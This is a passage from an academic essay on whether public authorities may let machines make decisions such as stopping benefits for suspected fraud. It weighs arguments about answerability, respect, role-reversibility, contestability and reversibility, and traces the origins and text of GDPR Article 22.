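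This objection works well for compensation, because repaying the claimant's lost €5,000 makes up the same loss whoever signs the transfer. But she may also want to know why the agency thought she was a cheat. The head of the agency may have no honest answer, because nobody there ever thought so. The payment stopped because a model gave her a score of 0.83. A minister who answers for a civil servant's decision can at least ask the civil servant for the reasons behind it.

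An agency can send a claimant an explanation written by a language model, but this may not count as giving her an answer. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) cites an argument by Sparrow and Flenady that giving reasons for a decision can itself be a moral act. On that view, the letter does not give the agency's reasons until someone there has read it and is prepared to stand by it. The paper also treats design choices as moral acts if they make people more likely to mistake a machine for a moral agent. Signing the model's letters "Anna, Benefits Team" would be such a choice, since the claimant would think a person had answered her.

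Officials need time to adopt a machine's reasons as their own. If an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions a day and an official spends one minute on each, the work takes about 167 hours, or 21 officials working eight-hour days. A large agency can afford that, but a minute is barely enough to read a letter, let alone check whether it is true. Claimants can blame an official who signs at that speed for a decision the official did not really make. This may be worse than having no signature, because the people who chose the model and the cut-off can also shift the blame to that official.

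An agency could instead assign its staff to the questions they can answer. Whoever set the cut-off at 0.80 can defend that choice in public. When a claimant objects, a named caseworker can study the file and either defend the decision on grounds the caseworker accepts or withdraw it. Everyone who wants an answer can then get one, even though a machine made nearly all the decisions. Answerability therefore requires a person to make the initial decision only when the harm would come too quickly for a later answer to help.

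### Being sorted

Some people find it degrading that a machine should decide about them, even if it decides correctly. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on how people perceive justice in algorithmic decisions, and the participants' concerns included arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. The fact that a decision was automated eased some concerns as well as raising others. In any case, feeling insulted and being wronged are different things, so the argument needs premises about how authorities should treat people:

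1. Authorities must treat people as persons with lives and reasons of their own, and never merely as objects to sort.
2. Only someone who can recognise a person as a person can treat her as one.
3. A machine cannot recognise anyone as a person.
4. So an authority that lets a machine decide about someone treats her as an object.

Binns quotes a similar argument from the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), that deciding about an individual by generalising about people like them is inconsistent with "respect based on the unique personality each of us possesses".

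Schauer discusses a puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen that shows why this is attractive. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but the organisers find only 499 tickets, so 501 spectators got in without paying. They pick any spectator and sue. The probability that this person did not pay is 50.1%, and civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely true than false. Cohen thinks it would be deeply unjust for the organisers to win, and most people agree.

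A statistician might propose charging all 1,000 spectators about half the price of a ticket. A benefits agency could do the same with 100 claimants who each score 0.83, cutting everyone's €1,000 a month by 83% to €170. The agency would withhold €83,000, the same amount as if it knew who the 83 cheats were, but it would pay every claimant the wrong amount. The 17 honest claimants could fairly say that the agency had treated them as fractions of a total.

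But it is hard to say which methods show this kind of disrespect. Liu and Liang (2020) point out in *What It Means to Respect Individuality* that supposedly pure statistical evidence against someone includes facts about him, such as his age, his race and where he was standing. The claimant's rent and her late forms are also facts about her. If it is wrong to sue a spectator based on a ticket count, it is just as wrong when a human lawyer does it, so the rodeo puzzle is about what evidence is good enough, whoever weighs it.

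A careless official may also show less respect than a machine does. The Dutch official who saw a student arrive by car and denied him a grant because of it did recognise him as a person. A claimant might much prefer to explain her addiction on a form than to a bored caseworker who may be a neighbour. The second premise is only that a human *can* show respect, so it doesn't follow that any particular official will.

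One can answer that the student has a complaint against the careless official, who owed him some attention and failed to give it, whereas nobody has that duty when a machine decides. That difference is real, but if it were enough to rule out machine decisions, it would also rule out letting a computer work out tax refunds. Nobody pays attention to those taxpayers, and hardly any of them feel like objects. The objection seems to depend on what a decision implies about the person. Applying a tax rate implies nothing about someone's character. Stopping her benefit for suspected fraud amounts to an accusation, and people reasonably expect an accuser to have considered whether it is true. The same applies to a finding that someone is dangerous or an unfit parent.

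Even then, it is the agency that fails to show her respect, because it decided she wasn't worth anyone's time. It could do better by telling her what it suspects and hearing her reply before it acts. If only a machine receives her reply, a defender of this argument will say that nobody has heard her. Someone who cares mainly about a fair result may not mind.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

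A juror who convicts a neighbour could find herself on trial before her neighbours next year. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, build an argument on this. Their ideal, role-reversibility, is that those who judge should be vulnerable to the effects of judgment themselves. The juror then judges with a sense of "there but for the grace of god", and the verdict becomes a form of self-rule, because citizens impose it on one another. The argument is short:

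1. In a democracy, only those who could face a judgment themselves may impose it on others.
2. A machine cannot go to prison, lose its home or live without an income.
3. So a machine may not impose judgments of these kinds.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue in their later article that role-reversibility is a reason to keep some judgment human even if machines become demonstrably better in every utilitarian sense, so their argument doesn't depend on any premise about accuracy. Their main example is the criminal jury, where they would accept robot jurors once the legal system has robot defendants. They think role-reversibility explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though they don't claim that juries were invented for this purpose.

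But many officials don't meet this condition either. A juror comes close, since the law she applies also binds her and anyone could be on the next jury. A benefits caseworker could lose her job and need benefits, though she is less likely to than most of the people she assesses. An immigration officer who is a citizen can't be deported from her own country, so she could never be in the position of the person she removes. A 60-year-old magistrate can no longer be in the position of a 24-year-old defendant.

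If the first premise requires a realistic chance of trading places, it rules out a great deal of human decision-making, including every deportation order made by a citizen. It would also be a reason to prefer juries, or panels that include former claimants, to professional officials. If the premise requires only that the judge be capable of suffering such a loss, every official meets it. But it isn't clear why that capacity should matter when an immigration officer, for example, knows what it is to have a home but also knows that this law will never take hers away.

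Vulnerability may matter because it makes people merciful, as Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue in their later article. This is partly a psychological claim, and the evidence from the Texas magistrates doesn't clearly support it. All of them were once young, yet some pairs of magistrates differed greatly in how they treated young defendants. People who have been through a hardship are also sometimes harder on others who complain of it.

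Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes the main reply in general form. Role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and AI judges might achieve those ends in another way, so it may be necessary only when the judges are human. For example, one might want human judges to be subject to the law because people who are exempt from a law tend to make it harsh or apply it in their own favour. That reason would not apply to a machine, which has no income to protect and no friends to let off.

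The people who control the machine, such as ministers and software executives, can choose a harsh cut-off at no risk to themselves if they will never claim benefits. Replacing caseworkers with a model also removes the officials who were most likely to need benefits one day. The ideal of role-reversibility could apply to the people who set the rules. A parliament might run its own members' expense claims through a fraud model and suspend payment at a score of 0.80. This would give members a reason to care how the 17 honest people in every 100 get their money back. It would preserve much of the ideal's appeal, but the machine would still decide, so it won't satisfy those who think that citizens must judge one another in person.

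### A machine more accurate than any official

Suppose that of every 1,000 payments the best officials stop, they stop 50 wrongly, while a new machine stops only 1 wrongly and catches just as many cheats. It also asks claimants for their side of the story and reads their letters. The five arguments then fare very differently:

| Argument | Does it survive the more accurate machine? | Decisions it covers |
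|---|---|---|
| Individual justice | No, if the machine can take account of facts nobody planned for | Any decision made from a fixed list of data |
| Judgment and mercy | The claim that machines are incapable does not; the claim that they lack standing does | Pardons, criminal sentences and other responses to wrongdoing |
| Answerability | Yes, but a person who can explain and withdraw the decision may be enough | Any serious decision, above all by a public authority |
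| Respect | In part, where a decision passes judgment on someone's character | Accusations of fraud, findings that someone is dangerous or an unfit parent |
| Shared vulnerability | Yes, if it matters for its own sake | Criminal verdicts, and perhaps other decisions where judge and judged could trade places |

An argument against delegation can withstand objections and still be too weak to justify the extra mistakes officials make. If the agency keeps its officials, 49 more honest people lose their income for every 1,000 payments it stops than if it used the machine. Someone would have to explain to those 49 that the agency chose human decisions out of respect for them, even though a machine would have decided their cases correctly. Most would surely rather have the money. For ordinary benefit decisions, the remaining arguments seem to justify requiring a person to answer for the result,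 but not much more.

A criminal conviction is different because it condemns someone in the community's name, and arguably only members of the community can do that. The claims about standing and shared vulnerability support each other here. Even so, reserving this judgment for humans does terrible harm if it means imprisoning more innocent people.

Authorities may not have to accept all of those mistakes. The arguments about mercy, respect and shared vulnerability mostly apply to machines that condemn people or impose burdens on them. They give little reason to stop a machine from sparing someone. A court could therefore require a guilty verdict from the jury but let the machine block it. A benefits agency could let its machine restore payments alone but stop one for suspected fraud only if a caseworker also believes the accusation. The machine would then prevent most of the officials' 50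 mistakes. More guilty people would escape, because either the human or the machine could let them off. Caseworkers would also have to reach their own view before seeing the machine's.

Such a rule would give people accused of fraud a human decision without giving one to everyone whose tax a computer calculates. It is narrower than the general legal right to a human decision that Huq (2020) argues against in *A Right to a Human Decision*.

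## Whether the three principles follow from non-delegable judgment

Even if some judgments about people, such as accusing a claimant of fraud, are non-delegable, that alone does not establish contestability, reversibility or subsidiarity as a limit on automated decisions. Deriving each principle requires an extra premise, which provides most of the support for that principle.

### A challenge that comes too late

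The derivation of contestability might go like this:

1. An agency may not leave it to a machine to judge that someone has committed fraud.
2. So if a machine has stopped a payment for suspected fraud, a person must judge the case.
3. A challenge brings the case before a person.
4. So claimants must be able to challenge these decisions.

A right to contest a decision brings in human judgment only after the machine has decided. Suppose a model stops a claimant's payment on 1 March and an official considers her challenge on 1 June. If the judgment was non-delegable, the agency did wrong in March, and a review in June can't change that. Similarly, a court that let software convict people, and offered a jury only to those who appealed, would not have kept the verdict for the jury. But if the June review is good enough, the agency was entitled to let a machine judge her in March, so the judgment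 was delegable.

The principle of non-delegable judgment also does not imply contestability. A caseworker who studied every file herself but allowed no appeals would have delegated nothing, yet nobody could contest her decisions. Deriving contestability from the principle requires adding that even a human's decision should not be final, perhaps because caseworkers make mistakes or because nobody should have unchecked power. Either reason would justify appeals against decisions by people and machines, whether or not judgment can be delegated.

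Contestability follows more easily from a non-delegable duty to answer for the result than from non-delegable judgment, since an agency can hardly answer for a decision if the claimant has nobody to question about it. But an agency with only that duty could still let a machine make the decision.

### Calling the machine's output provisional

A defender of the derivation can reply that the machine has not judged anyone, because its output is only a proposal until a human confirms it or the claimant accepts it.

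*AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts a rule like this. The software ranks households and builds a queue for human review, but it may not reject anyone on its own. A human sets the weights, can veto the result and can ask why the software ranked a household where it did.

If an official really judges each case before anyone loses aid, no machine has made the judgment. This avoids the dilemma but no longer supports contestability, because everyone gets a human judgment in advance, whether or not they complain. A low place in a queue can also leave people without aid when nobody has decided to reject them. If there is enough aid for 300 households and the reviewers stop when it runs out, the household in 900th place gets nothing, and no human has looked at its case.

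The alternative is to let the output become final unless the claimant objects. Suppose an agency sends out 1,000 notices and gives people two weeks to reply. An official judges the 200 cases in which someone objects, and the other 800 people lose their payments without a human judging their cases. Many of the 800 know they have cheated, but some were in hospital, or didn't open the letter, or didn't understand it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests reaching more of these people by using AI to explain decisions to claimants who can't afford a lawyer and tell them what evidence would help and how to appeal. This might raise the number of objections from 200 to 400, which would be worth doing, but there would still be 600 cases that no human had judged.

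Even for people who do object, a decision should count as provisional only if it has not yet taken effect. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) points out that an initial decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it. If a claimant's payments stop on the day of the notice, she may be unable to pay her rent, even though the decision was only a proposal.

### A human judgment that can prevail

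Reversibility follows from non-delegable judgment only if we also assume that the human's view must be able to prevail over the machine's. It can't prevail if nobody can undo the machine's decision.

The premise is plausible, but it supports a weaker requirement than reversibility. An official can also prevail by vetoing the decision before it takes effect, which leaves nothing to reverse. If a jury convicts someone and the state executes him, humans have made every judgment, but nobody can undo the result. So the premise requires an agency to get a human's judgment before any irreversible step, but permits the step afterwards.

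Non-delegable judgment also fails to explain much of what people want from a reversal. A claimant who borrowed money while her benefit was wrongly stopped has the same complaint about the €300 of interest and the false record at the credit bureau whether a model or a caseworker made the mistake. Her claim to have both put right depends on the agency having wronged her.

Where the premise does apply, people need the practical capacity to overrule the machine as well as the formal power to do so. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that an override means little without that capacity. It compares AI with independent central banks, whose power is tolerable partly because legislators can, and occasionally do, change a bank's mandate. An official who is allowed to restore any payment, but has ten seconds for each case and no access to the records, is in a much weaker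 position than those legislators.

### The nearest competent human

Subsidiarity is the hardest of the three principles to derive. The requirement that a human decide doesn't imply that the human should be local, since an official in the capital meets it as well as one in the claimant's town. Subsidiarity follows only with the further premise that the nearest competent person should decide.

Non-delegation can even conflict with subsidiarity. When parliament gives a power to a national board, the board should keep it under the legal maxim against delegation, while subsidiarity might favor passing it down to the towns. A town clerk who took over the decision would be closer to the claimant but would not be the decision-maker parliament chose.

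Two of the arguments for non-delegable judgment can partly supply the premise. If a human must decide because somebody has to notice unusual facts, a person nearby may notice more of them, though this reason is weaker when a language model can be used to ask good questions. If citizens must judge one another because they could trade places, there is some reason to draw a jury from the defendant's own community. Neither argument shows that a town should run its own fraud model. That depends on what town officials know and whether they can be trusted with the power, and these questions would arise even if all judgment were delegable.

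### Can a person agree to be judged by a machine?

Suppose the agency lets the claimant choose between a machine that can hear her challenge in two days and an official who can hear it in five months, and she chooses the machine. Whether her choice makes it acceptable for a machine to hear the challenge depends on whom human judgment was meant to benefit.

If an agency owes a person a human judgment for her own sake, because she deserves respect or an answer, she can presumably release the agency from that duty, just as a patient can turn down a second opinion. But some duties to judge belong to other people and serve other people. If a criminal verdict must come from citizens because it condemns someone in their name, the defendant's consent doesn't remove their reason for giving it. In American federal courts, a defendant can give up a jury trial only if the prosecution and the judge agree,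 which suggests that the jury doesn't exist only for the defendant's benefit. But the law doesn't treat the jury's duty as absolute, since a judge can decide the case alone once everyone agrees.

The claimant's case falls in between. The public has an interest in how its officials make accusations, but she is the one going without money, and it seems harsh to make her wait five months to protect a principle. Perhaps she can waive her right to have a human hear her own challenge, while the public is still entitled to have humans audit the system and answer for it.

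Her consent also has to be real. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) find that automated systems often fail a standard based on consent, because people can't see how the systems work and have no practical way to avoid them. Someone who needs €1,000 a month to live on cannot realistically refuse an agency's terms. The offer of two days or five months is also suspect, because the agency may have caused the five-month wait by dismissing its reviewers. The 800 people who never replied to the notice have not consented. European law's exceptions for consent and contract raise similar doubts.

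### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

The American law professor Aziz Huq doubts that the principles can be derived from a general right to a human decision. Huq considers such a right where governments use machine learning to hand out benefits or to coerce people. Humans already choose a model's goal, design and training data, so every system would satisfy a right to some human involvement. The right therefore has content only if it lets people challenge the machine's classification afterwards and have a person review their case. Huq thinks that none of the usual reasons supports such a right in general.

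His test case comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Accuracy is one possible justification for non-delegable judgment, but Huq answers that a right to accuracy may well favour machines, because they usually make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do.

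Another argument for non-delegable judgment is that people want to take part in decisions about them. But an official who assesses a claimant in two minutes may humiliate her more than software would. Huq argues that the hope of mercy cannot support a right to a human decision either, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

Huq gives more attention to the argument that people like Taylor have information the machine lacks. He replies that human reviewers also add errors. In several studies of criminal risk assessment, professionals who overrode the scores made the predictions less accurate. Huq also treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. The people who appeal may also not be the ones with good cases. In a later essay for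 Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines wealthy parents who get their children's deservedly low grades raised. If a model ignores an important fact, he would rather improve the model for everyone than correct its decisions for the few who complain.

Huq also considers the demands for reasons and for individual treatment. Governments often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and a model's designers had reasons when they built it. On individual treatment, Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. Only the friend's belief would change if the screen were red. Huq accepts that this difference matters when the state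 punishes people to deter others, since a penalty that doesn't depend on what people did deters nobody. But governments mostly use machine learning to predict the future, and a machine can use individual evidence too.

Finally, a right to a human decision might restrain powerful institutions. Huq sympathises with the aim but doubts that individuals appealing one at a time can achieve it. A political system can build in ways to correct itself without having a human decide each case.

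Huq thinks governments should not use machines where good data is lacking, where there is nothing well defined to predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. In other cases, he tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. The system would have to avoid relying on flawed training data, meet the industry's usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He leaves the details for later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the proposal more broadly, as a right to better decisions from humans or machines.

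### What Huq's alternative leaves out

Huq thinks the main question for someone in Taylor's position is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it got her case wrong. A benefits agency could therefore respect the right and still leave honest people without money. Of every 100 claimants who score 0.83, 17 are honest. They can't complain that the model is badly calibrated, but they still need someone to look at their evidence.

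Huq's evidence on overrides only partly applies to claimants. A probation officer who overrides a risk score is often trusting a hunch over a statistic, whereas a claimant who sends in a document is adding a fact. Reviewers could be good at taking new facts into account even if they are bad at judging when to override a score.

Huq also concedes that machines may be unsuitable when the main purpose of a decision is to allocate blame. This exception may cover stopping a benefit for suspected fraud, which both predicts that the claimant is cheating and accuses her of it. His rule against machines in ethical decisions was based on a technical limit, because in 2020 he saw no prospect of machines making such decisions effectively in the foreseeable future. Language models now write reasoned opinions on whole disputes, so anyone who wants to keep the rule has to explain why machines should not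 make these decisions even if they can, which is the kind of argument Huq had tried to do without.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) share his low opinion of human reviewers, saying that people often review algorithmic output badly. But they also think decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. If they are right on both points, having an official review a machine's decisions may combine the weaknesses of human and machine.

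### Correcting errors

If contestability doesn't follow from non-delegable judgment, it may just be a way to catch mistakes. On this view, appeals are justified when they prevent more harm than they cause.

Suppose a model stops 1,000 payments, 50 of them wrongly, and 200 people appeal, of whom 30 are honest. A reviewer restores the payments of 24 of the 30, but also wrongly restores those of 34 of the 170 cheats. The number of wrong outcomes rises from 50 to 60, as Huq fears. But at a cut-off of 0.80, a wrongful stop counts as four times as bad as a missed fraud. By that standard, the harm falls from 50 × 4 = 200 before the appeals to 26 × 4 + 34 = 138 after them. A net error rate does not show this reduction because it counts both kinds of error equally.

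This grounding also supports reversibility, because finding a mistake is of little use if nobody can correct it. It supports subsidiarity only where local staff make fewer or less harmful mistakes.

It also gives no reason to insist on a human reviewer. An AI that restored 28 of the 30 honest appellants and only 5 of the 170 cheats would be clearly better. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of public submissions on the subject, reports a proposal by Almada to have a trusted third party's algorithm check whether the original system had followed its rules, without revealing how that system worked. This would catch misapplied rules but not unjust ones. The study found that most submissions calling for human review did not mention that reviewers might be biased, slow or expensive.

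The AI reviewer must not share the first model's mistakes. If both were trained on records that classify insurance payouts as hidden income, both will reject the insurer's letter, and the claimant's appeal will fail for the same reason as the original claim. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that the reviewer be institutionally separate from the system that made the decision. This helps, but separate institutions can still buy the same model.

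### Freedom from arbitrary power

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason for contestability that applies even when decisions are correct. In the republican tradition he belongs to, people are unfree if they live at someone else's mercy, even if that person treats them well. The usual example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other is in a position to make. Pettit calls the remedy antipower, the ability to exercise some power in return.

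A benefits agency could dominate claimants with a model that never made a mistake. If officials can lower the eligibility cut-off whenever they like, and no one can make them justify it, claimants depend on their goodwill. The concern about domination therefore supports contestability even when there are no errors to correct, as non-delegable judgment was supposed to do. It also supports reversibility, because an agency that has to repair the damage it does can't interfere with impunity. Its support for subsidiarity is mixed, because moving a decision to a town reduces the ministry's power but may leave the claimant dependent on one caseworker's goodwill.

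Sparks and Jayaram think republicans should welcome automation because an automated system has no will of its own to impose. Pettit accepts official discretion if people can contest decisions, abuse is punished, officials are trusted, citizens have equal influence over the laws, and the laws rest on reasons that all can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even under these conditions, a police officer who decides whether there is "reasonable suspicion" to search someone still has power over that person. They would let people appeal either to a human or to another automated system, but they note that appealing to a human brings discretion back.

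On this view, an AI may hear appeals as long as the agency doesn't control it. A reviewer isn't independent if the ministry can retrain it whenever too many claimants win. The argument also fits simple software better than language models, which interpret vague standards much as officials do. Sparks and Jayaram set aside advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. If a reviewer became far more capable than the people overseeing it, they might be unable to tell whether it was still serving them. *Cognitive Comparability* expresses doubt that Pettit's idea of control through contestation can simply be extended to that case.

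Sparks and Jayaram have one reservation. A claimant can blame an official, and the official may feel that blame, which gives even a powerless person some influence. Nobody can sensibly resent software, and its designers can say they never foresaw the claimant's case. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure whether a free society needs this kind of influence or whether being able to criticise and appeal is enough.

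### Fair procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people accept decisions that go against them. According to Abiri, Tyler's answer is that they want a chance to speak, a neutral authority, respectful treatment and an explanation they can understand. Huq notes that later research has challenged the link between such treatment and obedience to the law.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether people want procedures for their own sake. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems at a time. The systems differed at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal, an audit for bias or a human assessment from the start. Offering an appeal to a human made people about 16 percentage points more likely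 to choose a system. This effect was about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, though it should have been larger at 30% if people wanted appeals only to fix mistakes. Involving a human in the original decision made people about 27 points more likely to choose a system, roughly the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

This is some evidence against a pure error-correction view, though the participants may just have liked the idea of an appeal without working out how often they would need one. Wang and colleagues didn't tell them how well the appeals worked or offer them appeals to a machine.

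*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on whether people would accept a machine as a judge. Participants thought proceedings before AI judges were less fair than those before human judges, but giving people a hearing before the AI reduced this gap and may close it. Chen and colleagues conclude that in some circumstances people see a robot court as no less fair than a human one. So if fair procedure means procedure that people experience as fair, an AI could hear some appeals now, and perhaps more as people get used to it.

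But an agency could earn people's acceptance without deserving it. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish between the public's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to its power and whether it is in fact entitled. Tyler's findings are therefore more useful as advice on how to run an appeal than as the reason for having one. They support reversibility only indirectly, since people who win an appeal and get nothing back are unlikely to feel respected, and they support local decision-making only where people trust a local decision-maker more.

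*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) suggests a compromise in which AI handles repetitive small claims and people can appeal to a human judge. This suits someone who wants a person to answer for the result. But if the initial judgment was non-delegable, the appeal again comes too late, because the AI has already made that judgment.

### When the principles conflict

Because the principles rest on different reasons, they can conflict. Local discretion, for example, makes central correction harder. If 300 towns run the same fraud model without changes and the ministry discovers that it wrongly counts insurance payouts as income, the ministry can protect every future claimant with one correction and find the past claimants affected by searching one database. If each town has set its own cut-off and let caseworkers overrule the scores, the ministry may have to reopen files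 in 300 offices to learn who lost money and why. Huq thinks prejudice is also easier to correct in a central system.

Appeals can also undermine subsidiarity. If a national tribunal's rulings on insurance payouts bind every town, the towns may have little left to decide after a few hundred rulings. Even if each ruling is right and treats claimants more equally, the tribunal would end up making policy that residents had wanted to make themselves.

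Reversibility and contestability conflict when an agency uses one as an excuse for neglecting the other. An agency that can restore a payment within a day may see no need to hear the claimant before stopping it, even though a day is too long for someone whose rent is due that afternoon.

How to settle such a conflict depends on why one wants the principles. Suppose the ministry finds that 60% of the towns' decisions to overrule the model are wrong, and proposes to end their power to overrule it. Someone who cares about errors would ask whether the wrong decisions mostly restored payments or stopped them, and might let the towns keep the power to restore payments but not to stop them. Someone who fears arbitrary power would first ask who could overrule the ministry.

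## Where Article 22 of the GDPR came from and what it says

European lawmakers restricted automated decisions without choosing among these reasons. They wanted to give people a say in decisions about them and to keep humans doing the judging. Both aims go back to a French law of 1978.

### A French rule about judges

In 1976 the French government proposed a law on computers and civil liberties. According to Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, the bill barred courts and public authorities from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. A separate article let people find out and contest the data and logic behind automated results that harmed them.

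Parliament made the rule stricter for courts and extended a weaker version to companies. Under the 1978 law, a judge assessing someone's conduct could not rely at all on automated processing that described the person's personality. Public authorities and companies could use such processing but not rely on it alone. The Senate's law committee wanted to preserve "the character of the judicial decision, certainly fallible, but essentially human". It thought people should not escape the responsibility of judging one another. Its reason can't have been accuracy, since it admitted that judges make mistakes. France kept the stricter rule for courts when it revised the law to fit the GDPR.

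The French rule for judges comes close to barring them from delegating a judgment. The right to contest covered any automated result used against a person, even if an official had also considered the case, so it did not depend on this rule.

### Two reasons for a European rule

Few countries followed France at first. In 1990 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a similar rule in a data-protection directive, an EU law that each member state carries out through its own legislation. The Commission, quoted in Bygrave's *Minding the machine* (2000), wanted people to be able to take part in important decisions about them. It feared that powerful institutions would decide about a person "on the sole basis of his 'data shadow'", the image of him in their records. The benefits claimant's data shadow includes a payment but not the insurer's letter that explains it.

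The Commission added a second reason when it rewrote the proposal in 1992. It said that software produced results with "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human might give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Computers could assist with a decision, but human judgment had to play a part. An employer, for example, could not reject an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. The Commission was more willing to let computers grant requests than refuse them. A bank could approve loans automatically, but it had to protect applicants whom the computer scored badly, perhaps by waiting until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

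These reasons support different rules. If people only need to take part, an automated system that lets the claimant give her side might be enough. If a human must judge, an official has to consider her case even if she says nothing. The second reason also fits the Commission's rule badly, because it concerns officials who trust computers too much, while the rule applied only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The rule might not cover a decision by an official who studied a file and then deferred too readily to the computer's score.

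The European Parliament wanted to allow automated decisions when people consented to them. The Commission refused, because consent does not protect someone in a much weaker position than the other party, such as a job-seeker dealing with an employer.

The directive became law in 1995. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. It had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The only safeguard it named was an arrangement for people to put their point of view, so little remained of the French right to contest. Bygrave compared Article 15 to a house of cards, because the right collapsed if any one of its conditions was missing. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) reports that authorities rarely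 enforced Article 15 and organisations easily got round it.

Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) explain in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the Commission's first GDPR proposal regulated measures based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Parliament preferred a right to object to profiling. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, returned to regulating automated decisions. The final Article 22 added express rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, as well as the exception for consent that the Commission had rejected in 1992.

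### Which decisions Article 22 covers

Paragraph 1 gives people "the right not to be subject to" a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller can avoid the whole article by avoiding any one of these elements.

There must first be a decision. Bygrave, writing about the same word in Article 15, argues that it covers any stance towards a person that is binding enough that the decision-maker is likely to act on it. The label doesn't matter, so an agency that stops a payment has still made a decision if it calls this a suspension. A computer's response can also count, even if no human formed an opinion about the person. It is less clear whether the claimant's score of 0.83 is a decision or only a step towards one, a question the EU's Court of Justice later considered in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

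The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. A legal effect changes someone's rights or duties, and stopping a benefit to which the claimant is entitled by law plainly does that. Refusing an online loan application or rejecting a job applicant may not change anyone's legal rights, but recital 71 of the GDPR gives both as examples of similarly significant effects. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help people interpret an EU law but are not binding themselves.)

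If 0.83 had only prompted a caseworker to phone the claimant, the effect would probably have been too small. The effect of most advertising is also too small, though repeatedly offering expensive loans to someone in financial trouble might be significant enough. Bygrave suggests that being judged by a machine could sometimes be a significant effect in itself, because it insults a person's dignity. But if it always were, the requirement of a significant effect would exclude almost nothing.

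Bygrave thinks Article 15 applied only to decisions that were significantly bad for the person. If the same is true of Article 22, the agency may let its software restore payments without human involvement.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the processing must evaluate the person. Article 15 required this, so it didn't apply when a cash machine refused a withdrawal because the account was empty. Article 22(1) drops that requirement, but recital 71 still refers to evaluating personal aspects. The claimant's fraud score would meet the requirement if it still applies. The dispute matters more for a hand-written rule that stops every payment when a form is two weeks late, because that rule doesn't evaluate the person.

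### When a human counts

The last element is that the decision be based *solely* on automated processing. People write the software, so a literal reading would cover no decisions at all. Bygrave therefore reads it as covering any process in which no person has a real influence on the outcome.

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of Europe's data-protection regulators, adopted a similar standard in its guidelines on automated decisions (WP251). Under this standard, human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the computer's results without influencing them, the decisions are still solely automated. The regulators also want controllers to record in their risk assessments how much humans do and at what stage.

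A caseworker who sees only the score of 0.83 and clicks to confirm would fail this standard. She may have the authority to restore the payment, but she hasn't seen the relevant data. It's harder to judge a caseworker who opens the file for two minutes, though her record may help. If about 17 of every 100 such claimants are honest, a caseworker who confirms all 100 stops is almost certainly missing some honest claimants. But she might be reading every file carefully and lack the documents that would clear them.

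Lazcoz and de Hert point out that Dutch courts have adopted the regulators' test, but that it mostly moves the dispute from the word "solely" to the word "meaningful". They also cite the legal scholar Maja Brkan, who doubts that a person could justify departing from a result that depends on complex relations among large amounts of data. This is a serious problem if the reviewer has to redo the calculation, but less so if she only has to ask whether the claimant's €6,000 came from an insurer.

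If a human really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the claimant loses its express right to contest. The article thus treats human judgment as a substitute for contestability. But a caseworker may study the claimant's file, misread the insurer's letter and stop the payment. The claimant would then have to rely on an ordinary benefits appeal, if national law gives her one. A job applicant rejected by a human recruiter may have no appeal at all.

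### Three exceptions and their safeguards

Paragraph 2 allows solely automated decisions in three situations, and the safeguards differ:

| Exception | Safeguards that Article 22 requires |
|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract | Suitable measures, including at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest |
| EU or national law authorises the decision | Suitable measures in the authorising law, which Article 22 does not list |
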